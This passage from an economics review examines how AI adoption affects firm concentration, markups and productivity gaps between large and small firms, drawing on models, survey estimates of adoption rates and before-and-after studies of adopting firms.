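Online job advertisements in the United States provide evidence that the relationship is changing. The share in which employers ask for AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to over 2.5% in 2025. Firooz and colleagues compared this share's growth in each industry with changes among listed companies in recent years, repeating an analysis that Babina and co-authors did for 2010–18. The table shows the change associated with one-standard-deviation faster growth in AI hiring.

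| | 2010–18 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales, percentage points | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Herfindahl index of concentration, log points | +26 | +0.6 |
| Markup, log points | +5.2 | +4.2 |

The link with concentration disappeared, and the later estimate for the largest firm's share is precise enough to rule out anything near the earlier 8 points. The link with markups persisted, from which Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has spread more because it became cheaper than because it became easier to adopt. That inference is less secure, because when they include industries with fewer than five listed firms, markups are linked with AI hiring only after 2018. Their markup measure also relies on cost of goods sold, so it has the same accounting weakness as De Loecker and colleagues' estimates.

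The link with concentration may have vanished for other reasons. Job advertisements identify firms that hire AI specialists, but since 2022 firms have been able to use generative AI without hiring any. The type of AI may also matter. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that cheaper computing favoured large firms with a lot of data, while better ways of processing raw data, such as today's language models, helped smaller firms. Van Reenen's objection to data on listed companies applies here too.

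The timing also fits the model poorly. Adoption rose rapidly but reached about 18% of firms only in the winter of 2025–26, according to the Census Bureau's survey, so it was probably below the turning point for most of 2019–25. Under the model, concentration should still have been rising in the industries that adopted fastest.

### Why concentration falls in the model

Firooz and colleagues take some of their parameters from other studies and set the rest to match American data, including the share of firms that use AI (18%) and the share of workers those firms employ (32%). In the fitted model, 15.2% of firms use AI, which is almost exactly the share at which concentration peaks, so the model predicts that concentration will fall if adoption spreads further.

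Much of that result follows from arithmetic. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, and the top ten sell €10 million each while the other 90 sell €2 million each. The most productive firms adopt AI first, and it raises an adopter's sales by 20%.

| Firms using AI | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten's share of sales | 35.7% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 39.7% | 38.0% | 35.7% |

The top ten's share of sales peaks once all ten have adopted AI, because every later adopter is a smaller firm. It returns to its starting point once every firm has adopted, because AI raises all firms' sales by the same proportion in this model. If AI instead raised sales by 30% at the top ten and 10% at the rest, the share would peak at 41.9% and settle at 39.6%, well above where it began. The forecast of falling concentration therefore depends on small firms benefiting from AI nearly as much as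 large ones.

Firooz and colleagues test this by letting firms improve AI with their own data, which large firms have more of. The hump remains, but the data advantage they allow is small. With their parameters, a firm with ten times as much data gets only about 23% more from the same AI and skilled staff, and that is before ordinary labour is added.

Firms in the model also differ less in productivity than real firms do. The standard deviation of log productivity is 0.1, which implies that a firm at the 90th percentile is about 1.3 times as productive as one at the 10th. Syverson's figure for American manufacturing plants is 1.92. Firooz and colleagues took the 0.1 from a study of how much firms' productivity fluctuates over time, not how much it differs between firms. With a realistic spread, many more firms would be too far below the threshold to adopt AI, and the fall in concentration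 would probably come later.

Finally, the model is static and has a fixed number of goods-producing firms. A leader cannot use its early profits to build digital capital over several years, and a small firm cannot go out of business before AI becomes cheap enough for it. Leaving out these two possibilities favours small firms. The model also leaves out research, so it predicts the level of productivity but not its long-run growth.

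The model's prediction depends as much on the definition of "adoption" as on any parameter. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey of senior executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms used AI. By that count, the economy passed the turning point long ago. If adoption instead means the reorganisation that the fixed cost represents, far fewer than 18% of firms may have done it, and concentration could still have some way to rise.

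The model also supports a small subsidy for AI adoption, because markups lead firms to produce too little. A subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue corrects some of this underproduction, and the gain is worth 0.35% of consumption. Larger subsidies do more harm than good. The optimal subsidy is small even though the model's treatment of diffusion is optimistic.

### What to look for as AI spreads

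In Akcigit and Ates's model, the effect of AI depends on whether it makes leaders easier to copy. An AI assistant that gives small firms the know-how of large ones would raise the catch-up rate. Laggards' productivity should then grow faster than the frontier's, more industries should have close competitors, and growth should rise. If the useful systems depend on data that leaders keep to themselves, the catch-up rate should fall further.

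In the model of Aghion and colleagues, AI that makes a large company easier to manage would lead efficient firms to expand into new markets. At first, productivity should grow faster, concentration should rise, and the typical firm's markup should fall. Some years later, other firms should do less research.

In De Ridder's model, the effect of AI depends mainly on how much of its cost is fixed. A bakery that pays for AI by the query can use it at any scale, and if that were the whole cost, AI would help small firms as much as large ones. If most of the cost lies in reorganising the business, a few firms will do it well, and eventually start-ups will become rarer, research spending will rise and growth will fall.

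AI has no special role in Liu, Mian and Sufi's model. The model implies that how well followers do will depend on interest rates, so heavy borrowing to build data centres could help them if it keeps rates up.

The recent acceleration in American productivity does not show which of these possibilities is right, because the models of Aghion and colleagues and of De Ridder also predict faster growth at first, even when the long-run outcome is bad. An increase in start-ups would not show it either, since entry rises at first in De Ridder's model. Concentration is a better early sign, because it should already be falling as adoption spreads if Firooz and colleagues are right, but should keep rising for years if AI works like earlier software.

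## Surveys and usage records: which firms use AI, and how much

In Firooz and colleagues' model, the largest firms' share of sales starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI. Estimates of whether an economy has reached that point depend heavily on the survey. For 2025, estimates ranged from 18% of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey to 88% of organisations in a McKinsey survey that Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) cite in *Firm Data on AI*.

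### Why the estimates differ

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys. The Census Bureau sends a short questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, the Real-Time Population Survey asks individual workers, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Census responses to calculate a rate of AI use that weights each firm by its employment. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, counts the customers that pay for an AI product, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports Ramp's figures.

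| What the figure counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census Bureau) | September 2025 | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | end of 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | 41% |
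| Ramp customers paying for an AI product | September 2026 | over 50% |
| Firms using AI, according to executives, weighted by employment (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | November 2025 | 78% |

Weighting firms by employment matters because most firms are small, but most people work for large ones. Suppose one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

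Allen thinks the estimates differ probably mainly because the surveys use different samples and count different things. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points below the executives' rate.

Differences in what the surveys count as AI probably explain much of the remaining gap. The executives saw a list of technologies, including text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticked any their firm currently used. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the past two weeks, and some respondents may take it to mean substantial use. A list also reminds people of tools they would not have thought of as AI. When the question covers only large language models, the executives' figure falls from 78% to 54%.

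The surveys also differ in who answers them. About one in ten Census respondents does not know whether the business uses AI, whereas a chief financial officer usually does. But Allen suggests that senior executives may give answers that are too high because they are under pressure to look modern. The Census sample is very large, but the response rate was only about 10%, so it may not be fully representative either. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the percentage of firms that have adopted AI, and treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it.

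British figures vary just as widely. An official survey put adoption at 9% of firms in 2023. Other surveys found that 25% had made specific investments in AI by 2024 and that 49% used it in 2025. The share was 71% in the Bank of England's panel of executives in the winter of 2025–26. Some of the difference reflects real growth, since the share in the Bank's panel had risen by ten points in less than a year.

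### A change of question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used AI to write its advertisements, but not to make its furniture, could correctly answer no. That month the Bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes the old question as confusing and says that it left out finance, sales and customer service.

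After the survey question was reworded, the national rate rose from about 10% to 17% within weeks. The new wording raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, from roughly 5% to 12%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, from roughly 23% to 33%. Manufacturers were therefore using AI mostly in the office. Joining the series from before and after the change would show a false surge in AI use at the end of 2025.

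Ramp's measure misses free tools and AI built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed notes. Its customers are also probably keener on software than most firms, since they chose a digital spending service.

The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The new term seems to have made little difference to the results. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists national rates of 24.6% for the last survey with the old term, and 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two with the new one.

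### Is the gap between large and small firms closing?

The table shows rates of AI use among American firms, by firm size, in early October 2026. Willison calculated the rates from Census data, and each is an average over six successive surveys.

| Employees | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–19 | 20–49 | 50–99 | 100–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 23.3% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 27.9% | 33.5% | 40.7% |

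The rate of AI use barely changes with firm size up to about 50 employees, though it is slightly higher among the very smallest firms than among slightly larger ones. Above about 50 employees, it rises steeply with size.

Large firms have increased their lead in AI use. At the start of 2026 about 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 18% of all firms. By October the figures were 41% and 23%, so the gap had grown from 12 percentage points to 17 or 18. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed, at about 1.7. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to May, reports that use rose among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. The smallest firms have since started to use AI more, but not fast enough to catch up. Ramp's data also show AI spreading fastest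 among large and medium-sized firms.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. The share of these firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. The rates by firm size below come from TechRound for 2023 and from Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) for 2024. Both cite or repeat the official figures.

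| EU firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10–49 employees) | 6.4% | 11% |
| Medium (50–249) | 13% | 21% |
| Large (250 or more) | 30.4% | 41% |
| Large firms' lead over small, in points | 24 | 30 |
| Large firms' rate divided by small firms' | 4.8 | 3.7 |

AI adoption was growing faster among small firms in relative terms, but they were falling further behind large firms in percentage points, which matters more for the productivity gap. If AI made every user 10% more productive, it would have raised the average large firm's productivity by about 3.0% in 2023 and 4.1% in 2024, and the average small firm's by 0.6% and 1.1%. The large firms' lead from AI would have grown from 2.4 to 3.0 points.

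European and American rates of AI use are not comparable. By 2024, 41% of large EU firms used AI, a level that large American firms reached about two years later on the Census measure. This gap is much more likely to come from differences in the survey questions than from Europe being so far ahead.

The gap in adoption between large and small firms also overstates how differently their employees work. If one worker in twenty used AI, and these workers were spread at random across firms, about 19% of four-person firms would have at least one user, as would practically every 250-person firm. The actual gap is much smaller, so respondents at large firms evidently do not report that their firm uses AI just because someone there uses a chatbot.

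### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues conducted the largest comparable survey of executives, asking senior managers at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four panels and a university the fourth. They recruited the American and British participants by telephone to verify their identities and did not pay them, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

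On average 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text, which 41% of firms did. Executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all in a typical week.

In the revised version of *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of firms reported that AI had not affected their labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. An earlier abstract put the share reporting no effect on either at "over 80%". Since 31% of the firms did not use AI, the 11% that reported an effect on productivity were about one in six users.

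The average reported gain was 0.29% over three years. This is an approximation, because executives chose between broad categories, such as an increase of less than 5%, and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a value to each. An executive who believed that AI had added half a percent may well have chosen "no impact", so the average could be somewhat too low. But a great many executives would have had to answer this way for the true average to be large.

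The executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Larger and higher-paying British firms expect the biggest productivity gains. If they are right, AI will widen the lead of firms that are mostly ahead already. These executives have forecast their firms' sales and hiring accurately in the past, but they had years of experience with both and have very little with AI.

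Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives. More than half of their firms had invested in AI by the end of 2025, though fewer than half of the smaller ones had. Of the firms that had not invested, 42% thought the technology was too immature and 36% said their workers were not trained to use it.

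To measure the gains, Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. If AI raised revenue by 1% and employment by 0.4%, for example, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 0.6%.

| Gain in labour productivity from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
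| Implied by reported revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The implied figures come from *AI, productivity, and work*, a column by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, who attribute the difference to delays before better work turns into sales and to quality improvements that revenue does not yet reflect. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that some of the time AI saves never becomes output. If software saves each baker half an hour a day, the owner can fairly claim that the staff are more productive, but revenue per worker rises only if the bakery sells more bread or employs fewer people.

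Both estimates also depend on the same executives' judgment of what AI caused, so they are not measurements like the company accounts in Orbis. The gains were most closely associated with new products and reaching customers, rather than cutting costs. A firm that uses AI to find customers may take them from a rival, which would widen the gap between the two firms without adding much to the economy's output.

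### How few tasks AI reaches

Bonney and colleagues used the Census Bureau's additional questions about AI, which about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, purchasing and distribution were the least common.

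Of the firms using AI, 43%, or about 8% of all firms, used it in more than three business functions. That is well below Firooz and colleagues' 15% threshold, if the threshold refers to firms that have reorganised their work around AI.

Individual workers' use of AI was similarly narrow. In 65% of the firms where workers used generative AI, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task, most often writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of firms used AI only to help people with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had handed tasks over to AI, 71% had handed over only a small number.

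Workers used AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it as a business. In some firms, employees had started using it on their own before management acted, and in others management had bought a system that the staff did not use in their own tasks. Adoption by individual employees costs firms little and could spread quickly to small firms. It probably doesn't build much digital capital, though, because the firm loses what employees have worked out alone when they leave.

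In Census Bureau figures quoted in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more business functions were more likely to cut jobs, so cuts may become more common as firms extend their use of it.

### Intensity of use

Firm size predicts whether a firm uses AI much better than it predicts how intensively the firm uses it. Baslandze and colleagues found that, among firms that invest in AI, small ones spend somewhat more per employee than large ones. In European Central Bank survey data, small and young firms also report intensive use more often. In a firm of five, one employee who uses AI heavily can change how a fifth of the work gets done, while a firm of 5,000 may have a licence for everyone but only a few heavy users.

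Surveys of workers suggest that heavy use is still unusual. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Daily use and overall use had both grown by about a third in a year, so daily users made up about the same share of all users as before.

Usage records from the companies that supply AI show a more dramatic gap between firms. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the 10% of OpenAI's business customers that used AI most heavily generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per user as the median customer in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June.

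Agents could produce a tripling in five months even if most people didn't change how they work. An agent that writes and tests software generates far more text than a person asking questions. Suppose that an ordinary user generates 10,000 tokens a week and a programmer with an agent generates 100 times that. If seven of a firm's 100 users are such programmers, its average per user is about eight times that of a firm with none. OpenAI's business customers together now generate more tokens with Codex, its coding agent, than with ChatGPT, so a good part of the widening probably reflects which firms have programmers using agents.

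Tokens are also a cost to the firm rather than a measure of what it produces. A firm can generate eight times as many because its staff do eight times as much with AI, because its agents keep retrying tasks they fail, or because nobody has told employees to use a cheaper model. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, acknowledges that high use does not necessarily mean high productivity and that the return on AI spending is hard to measure.

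A supplier's records also cover only its own customers. A firm that does most of its work with Anthropic's Claude looks like a light user in OpenAI's data, and by the autumn of 2026 more firms in Ramp's data paid Anthropic than any other provider Ramp tracks. Firms that use no AI are missing, so the median customer is already ahead of most of the economy. The top 10% in June may not be the same firms as in January, just as the frontier in Orbis changes from year to year.

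Chatterji expects a familiar pattern, in which early adopters surge ahead and other firms follow once the gains are proven. Internet access did spread to nearly every firm. Productivity has followed this pattern less closely, since laggards in digital-intensive industries have caught up more slowly than those elsewhere.

### What predicts adoption

In Ramp's data, AI use depends more on a firm's industry than on its size. The Census Bureau's figures for early May 2026 show that 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Economists usually measure the productivity gap between firms in the same industry, so differences in AI use between industries cannot widen it. AI's effect on that gap depends on which firms within each industry adopt it.

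For British firms, Yotzov and colleagues matched their survey to company accounts. Firms were more likely to use AI than others in the same industry if they had higher labour productivity, more employees, higher wages or younger directors. Firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025 were also more likely to use it, perhaps because AI helped them or because growing firms had money to try it. In simple comparisons, older firms were less likely to use AI.

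*Who Adopts AI?* (2026), a study of Danish firms that combines surveys with administrative records on firms and their employees, reports a different result on productivity. Adoption depended mainly on firms' capabilities rather than their performance. The strongest predictors were size, digital infrastructure, and a more educated workforce with more people trained in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

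The two results can be reconciled because the British regressions include wages, which partly reflect skills, but no measure of digital infrastructure or education. A productive British firm may adopt AI because it already has good data systems and trained staff, which also made it productive. If so, a laggard with good systems and skilled workers would adopt AI almost as readily as a leader, but few laggards have them.

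Management quality probably matters in the same way, but the evidence is less direct. In *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, van Ark argues that weak investment in management and digital capabilities slows the spread of new technology in Europe, though the argument is about technology in general and relies on industry data. The British results are perhaps more relevant, since directors' age still predicts AI adoption after controlling for the firm's productivity, size and wages. A firm can replace its directors more easily than it can rebuild its data systems, so some of the gap in adoption may be easier to close than the gap in digital capital.

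## Firms before and after adopting AI: observational studies

Most firms that adopt AI were already ahead of others, so a simple comparison overstates AI's benefits. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) matches Orbis accounts to the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 firms. Between 2019 and 2024, AI users sold about 16 log points more per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. The difference shrank to about 3 log points once the researchers controlled for each firm's assets, investment, debt and profitability a year earlier.

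How a firm gets AI may matter as much as whether it does. A firm can build its own by hiring specialists to train models on its data, or it can rent a finished tool from a supplier. Building should favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed, as with the software in De Ridder's model. Small firms should have a better chance with rented tools.

### Separating AI from the firms that choose it

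Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a bakery starts planning its orders with AI and its sales grow by 20% over the next year, while sales at a similar bakery without AI grow by 12%. The method credits AI with the other 8 points:

effect = change at adopters − change at comparison firms

Comparing how much adopters and non-adopters changed over the same period removes the effect of any permanent advantages. But if adopters were already growing faster by the same margin before adoption, AI contributed nothing to the gap. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups were growing at the same rate beforehand, and often match each adopter with firms that resembled it at the start.

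Firms also adopt AI in different years, which can hide a real effect. Suppose AI raises a firm's sales by 5% a year, starting in the year of adoption, and firm A adopts in 2018 and firm B in 2020. Both gain 5% in 2020, so comparing B with A suggests that AI has no effect. Newer studies avoid this problem by comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted.

The choice of comparison firms can change the estimated effect of adopting AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, found that American firms that paid for AI were larger and had been growing faster than firms that never did. They therefore compared adopters with firms that adopted later, which were more similar to them. When they compared adopters with firms that never adopted, the estimated effect on employment was larger, as one would expect if part of it reflected differences between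 the firms rather than the effect of AI.

Matching can't correct for differences that aren't in the data, such as an ambitious new manager who buys AI and also opens three branches. To correct for those, researchers need an instrumental variable, which in this case is something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but doesn't affect its growth in any other way.

Even a fair comparison measures only how adopters do relative to other firms. Suppose two bakeries each sell €1,000 of bread a day, and the one with AI takes €100 of daily sales from the other. The estimated gain is €200 a day (1,100 minus 900), although the two together still sell €2,000.

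### AI built in-house

The benchmark study for the years before generative AI is *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024). They measured AI investment by counting AI workers, much as Tambe and colleagues counted IT staff. To identify AI skills, they used about 180 million American job advertisements and calculated how often each skill appeared alongside core AI terms such as machine learning. This was 90% of the time for TensorFlow, a software library for training models, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched résumés covering about 64% of the American workforce for the 67 skills most closely tied to AI.

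AI workers were 0.29% of the staff of listed companies in 2018, up from 0.04% in 2007, and at the median company the share did not rise between 2010 and 2018. Babina and colleagues left out technology and professional services firms to study companies that use AI rather than those that invent it. Among the remaining 1,052, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers from 2010 to 2018 was associated with 19.5 log points more growth in sales, 18.1 in employment and 22.3 in market value over the same period.

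Sales and employment grew by almost the same amount, so sales per worker hardly changed, and the researchers found no link with MFP either. Growth came with more trademarks and product patents, but no more patents on production methods. In-house AI before 2019 made firms larger without making them measurably more productive, so it is unlikely to have widened the productivity gap directly. It could still have moved business towards firms that were already large.

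The table shows the extra growth over the eight years, in log points, for each standard deviation of AI investment. The thirds are based on firms' 2010 employment within each sector.

| | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1 | −2.1 | +0.8 |
| Middle third | +18.3 | +15.7 | +17.0 |
| Largest third | +20.4 | +18.2 | +24.2 |

The main difference in gains was between the smallest third of firms and the rest. Middle-sized firms gained nearly as much as large ones, and leaving out the largest 5% of firms barely changes the overall result, so a handful of superstars don't account for it. Babina and colleagues attribute the pattern to data, which large firms collect in the ordinary course of business. For instance, a biotech company with a large private collection of chemical compounds can train models that its rivals can't.

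Measurement error may explain part of the zero estimate for small firms. If a firm with 50 employees hires one AI specialist, its share of AI workers rises by 2 percentage points, close to the 99th-percentile increase among all companies. A single hire can therefore look like a very large investment, and this noise biases the estimate towards zero. Babina and colleagues control for the number of résumés at each firm, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

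The timing supports a causal reading, since firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand and their sales rose only after two or three years. The study also uses firms' 2010 links to universities that were already strong in AI research as an instrument for AI investment. Firms that had recruited from these universities found it easier to hire AI graduates later, when they were scarce, and the links did not predict growth before 2010. In the instrumented estimates, AI investment again raises growth.

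A company that recruited heavily from research universities in 2010 may also have had plenty of digital capital, which could have helped it grow with or without AI. Babina and colleagues control for the universities' general rank and strength in computer science and, in a separate test, for firms' other IT investment. Neither changes the result much. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size, since a gain of about a fifth in sales for a change in a tiny fraction of the workforce must include the effect of a great deal of other spending. The researchers warn against reading the gain as the return on hiring AI staff.

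Industries that invested more in AI grew overall, at least among listed companies, so the firms using AI were not simply taking customers from their rivals. Those industries also became more concentrated, but Firooz and colleagues no longer found this link for 2019–25.

Morse and Nain (2026) study firms that draw on AI for their own patented inventions. Output, profits and employment grew faster at these firms. Unlike Babina and colleagues, Morse and Nain trace the growth to better production methods as well as new products.

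### AI software that specialists install

There is a large middle ground between building AI and renting it, in which a firm buys or downloads the tools but still needs skilled people to use them. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) studies this using a commercial database that records which IT products companies have installed at each site, and when. The AI products include TensorFlow and the machine-learning services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The sample is 2,600 listed American companies that filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021. Of these, 518 installed an AI product, the earliest in 2016. The study ends before ChatGPT's release.

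For each year of adoption, Acharya and colleagues compared firms that had just adopted AI with firms that had not yet done so, from five years before adoption to five years after. Three years after adoption, adopters filed about 19% more patents than the comparison firms, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Adopters also spent more on research, but not on buildings or equipment, and their operating costs did not fall relative to sales.

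Multifactor productivity (MFP) rose by about 9% relative to the comparison firms, while employment and capital did not change. Babina and colleagues found the opposite, with employment rising and MFP unchanged. Both results are consistent with AI helping firms to develop new products, but they have different implications for the productivity gap. Differences between the samples may explain some of the conflict, since every company in the later study holds patents and many are technology firms.

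Higher prices may also explain some of the measured productivity gain. Acharya and colleagues compute MFP from value added, so a company that charges more for a better product looks more productive even if its factory runs as before. The gain could be real, since customers may be getting a better product, but it is not evidence that adopters make things with less labour or capital.

The 9% gain for adopters may not have widened the gap among these firms. Adopters were larger than firms that never adopted, but their average MFP over the sample was lower, so at least some of them were catching up.

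Part of adopters' gain relative to non-adopters came from a fall in MFP at non-adopters. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimate this fall at 0.7% in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, the slides for a talk about the study. Non-adopters may have lost business to adopters. After subtracting the fall, the researchers estimate that adoption left MFP in the whole economy about 0.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a one-time rise in the level of MFP.

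Acharya and colleagues also found that large firms did not gain more than small ones in the number or type of patents, and found only weak evidence that they gained more in citations. Companies short of finance gained as much as others, and those with a single line of business gained more on several measures, perhaps because their data are more consistent. These tests cover only patents, so they do not show that small firms shared equally in the productivity gain.

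This result doesn't necessarily contradict Babina and colleagues, because the two studies draw the line between large and small firms in different places. Acharya and colleagues call a firm large if its assets are at least the average for its industry. A few giants pull that average up, so most companies fall below it, including many that would be in the middle third of the earlier study. In that study, too, the middle and top thirds gained about equally. A split at the average can't show whether the very smallest listed companies gain less.

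### What European firms gained

Aldasoro and colleagues cover a much wider range of firms, including those with as few as five employees. But their survey asks only whether a firm uses "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in part or all of its business, so a yes could mean that the firm rents AI, builds its own or does some kinds of ordinary data analysis.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers matched each European firm with five American firms in the same sector and size class. The matched firms had similar investment per employee and were also similar in whether they had issued shares or bonds, had recently introduced something new, and tracked their performance against formal targets. If most of the five used AI, the researchers treated the European firm as a user, whether or not it actually used AI. They relied on American firms because those firms' choices should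 not depend on how any particular European company is doing.

On this measure, AI raised sales per employee by about 4% and value added per employee by 3.4%. Employment did not change, and wages per employee were about 3% higher. The gain was greater at firms that put more of their investment into training, software and data, which is consistent with evidence that the gains from new technology depend on digital capital.

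| Employees | Estimated effect on sales per employee | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −6% | ±13 points |
| 10–49 | −4% | ±9 points |
| 50–249 | +4% | ±5 points |
| 250 or more | +8% | ±5 points |

Large firms gained the most and small firms apparently gained nothing, as in the study by Babina and colleagues. But the estimates for small firms are too imprecise to show that they gained less than medium-sized firms, because a true gain of 4% is within the margin of error. The evidence that small firms gained less than large ones is stronger, though still imprecise.

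Well-run, innovative firms tend to be more productive even without AI, and the 4% estimate probably includes some of that advantage. The researchers' later controls remove differences in country, sector, size, assets and profitability, but not in performance tracking or innovation, two of the four characteristics that determine which firms count as likely AI users. The matching does little to separate the effect of good management from that of AI.

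Taken at face value, the figures imply that AI widens the gap between large and small firms only modestly. About 45% of large European firms in the survey used AI, weighted by value added, so an 8% gain at each firm using it would raise the average large firm's productivity by about 3.5%. That is small compared with the lead large firms already had in sales per person, and most productivity differences within industries are between firms of similar size.

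### Ready-made AI for every shop

The best evidence on rented AI comes from *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It studies a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 added generative AI to the software merchants use to run their online shops. One set of tools, launched in April, writes titles and makes product images and videos. Another, launched in July, suggests products and suppliers, compares a shop with its competitors and helps answer customers. The platform trained the models and combined its own data with each shop's. Every shop could use the tools free for a month, then pay RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

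Small shops that use AI without hiring specialists rarely show up in job advertisements or patents, but the platform's records cover them. Barwick and colleagues could see each shop's requests to the AI and its monthly orders and sales from October 2023 to July 2025.

One study matched adopters with similar shops and compared the changes in their sales and orders, concentrating on shops with yearly sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000). Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so the average order was only about 3% larger. An instrumental-variables analysis confirmed the result. The smallest shops had the largest proportional gains.

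The fee is small for these shops. A shop with annual sales of RMB 100,000 would pay RMB 1,188 and sell about RMB 51,600 more, so it would recover the fee if it kept more than 2.3% of the extra sales. A shop of that size could not afford to hire an AI specialist.

In theory, the smallest shops need not gain most. The tool helps weak shops more because it partly duplicates what capable shops can already do, but well-managed shops may be better at choosing which suggestions to follow. Among these merchants the first effect was stronger. Adopters changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order, and shops whose costs had been highest relative to sales benefited most. Gains were also larger in markets where demand is hard to predict, especially for small shops, presumably because they had the least information of their own.

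A gain of half is very large for a $14 tool, and it may overstate what other firms can expect. A merchant may start using AI just when she decides to put more effort into her shop. Matching on past sales can't account for that decision, so the estimate depends heavily on how good the instruments are. The platform also controls which listings shoppers see, so some of the gain could come from better placement if its search system favours the richer listings its own tools produce.

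Barwick and colleagues compared product categories to test whether adopters had gained only at other shops' expense, as they would have if better placement were the whole explanation. In categories where shoppers and merchants had been less well informed about each other, existing shops sold more after the tools arrived, new shops opened and more new products appeared. They conclude that AI enlarged markets instead of only moving sales from one shop to another. That is convincing for the platform as a whole, but some of the extra sales may have come from other websites or physical shops.

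The outcome is also sales, not productivity. Less staff time per order suggests that output per hour rose, but the sample leaves out larger sellers, so we can't tell from it whether small shops narrowed the gap with the big brands.

### Paying for AI and hiring more people

Kharazian and colleagues study AI purchases in the United States using payments that 21,559 firms made through Ramp's company cards and bill-paying service. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They rank adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months and link the payments to employment records built from online professional profiles.

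Over the first two years, headcount grew by 10.2% more at the third of adopters that spent the most per employee than at similar firms that had not yet adopted. The other two thirds had no detectable change in headcount. Entry-level jobs at the heavy spenders rose by 12%, which is evidence against the fear that firms use AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners.

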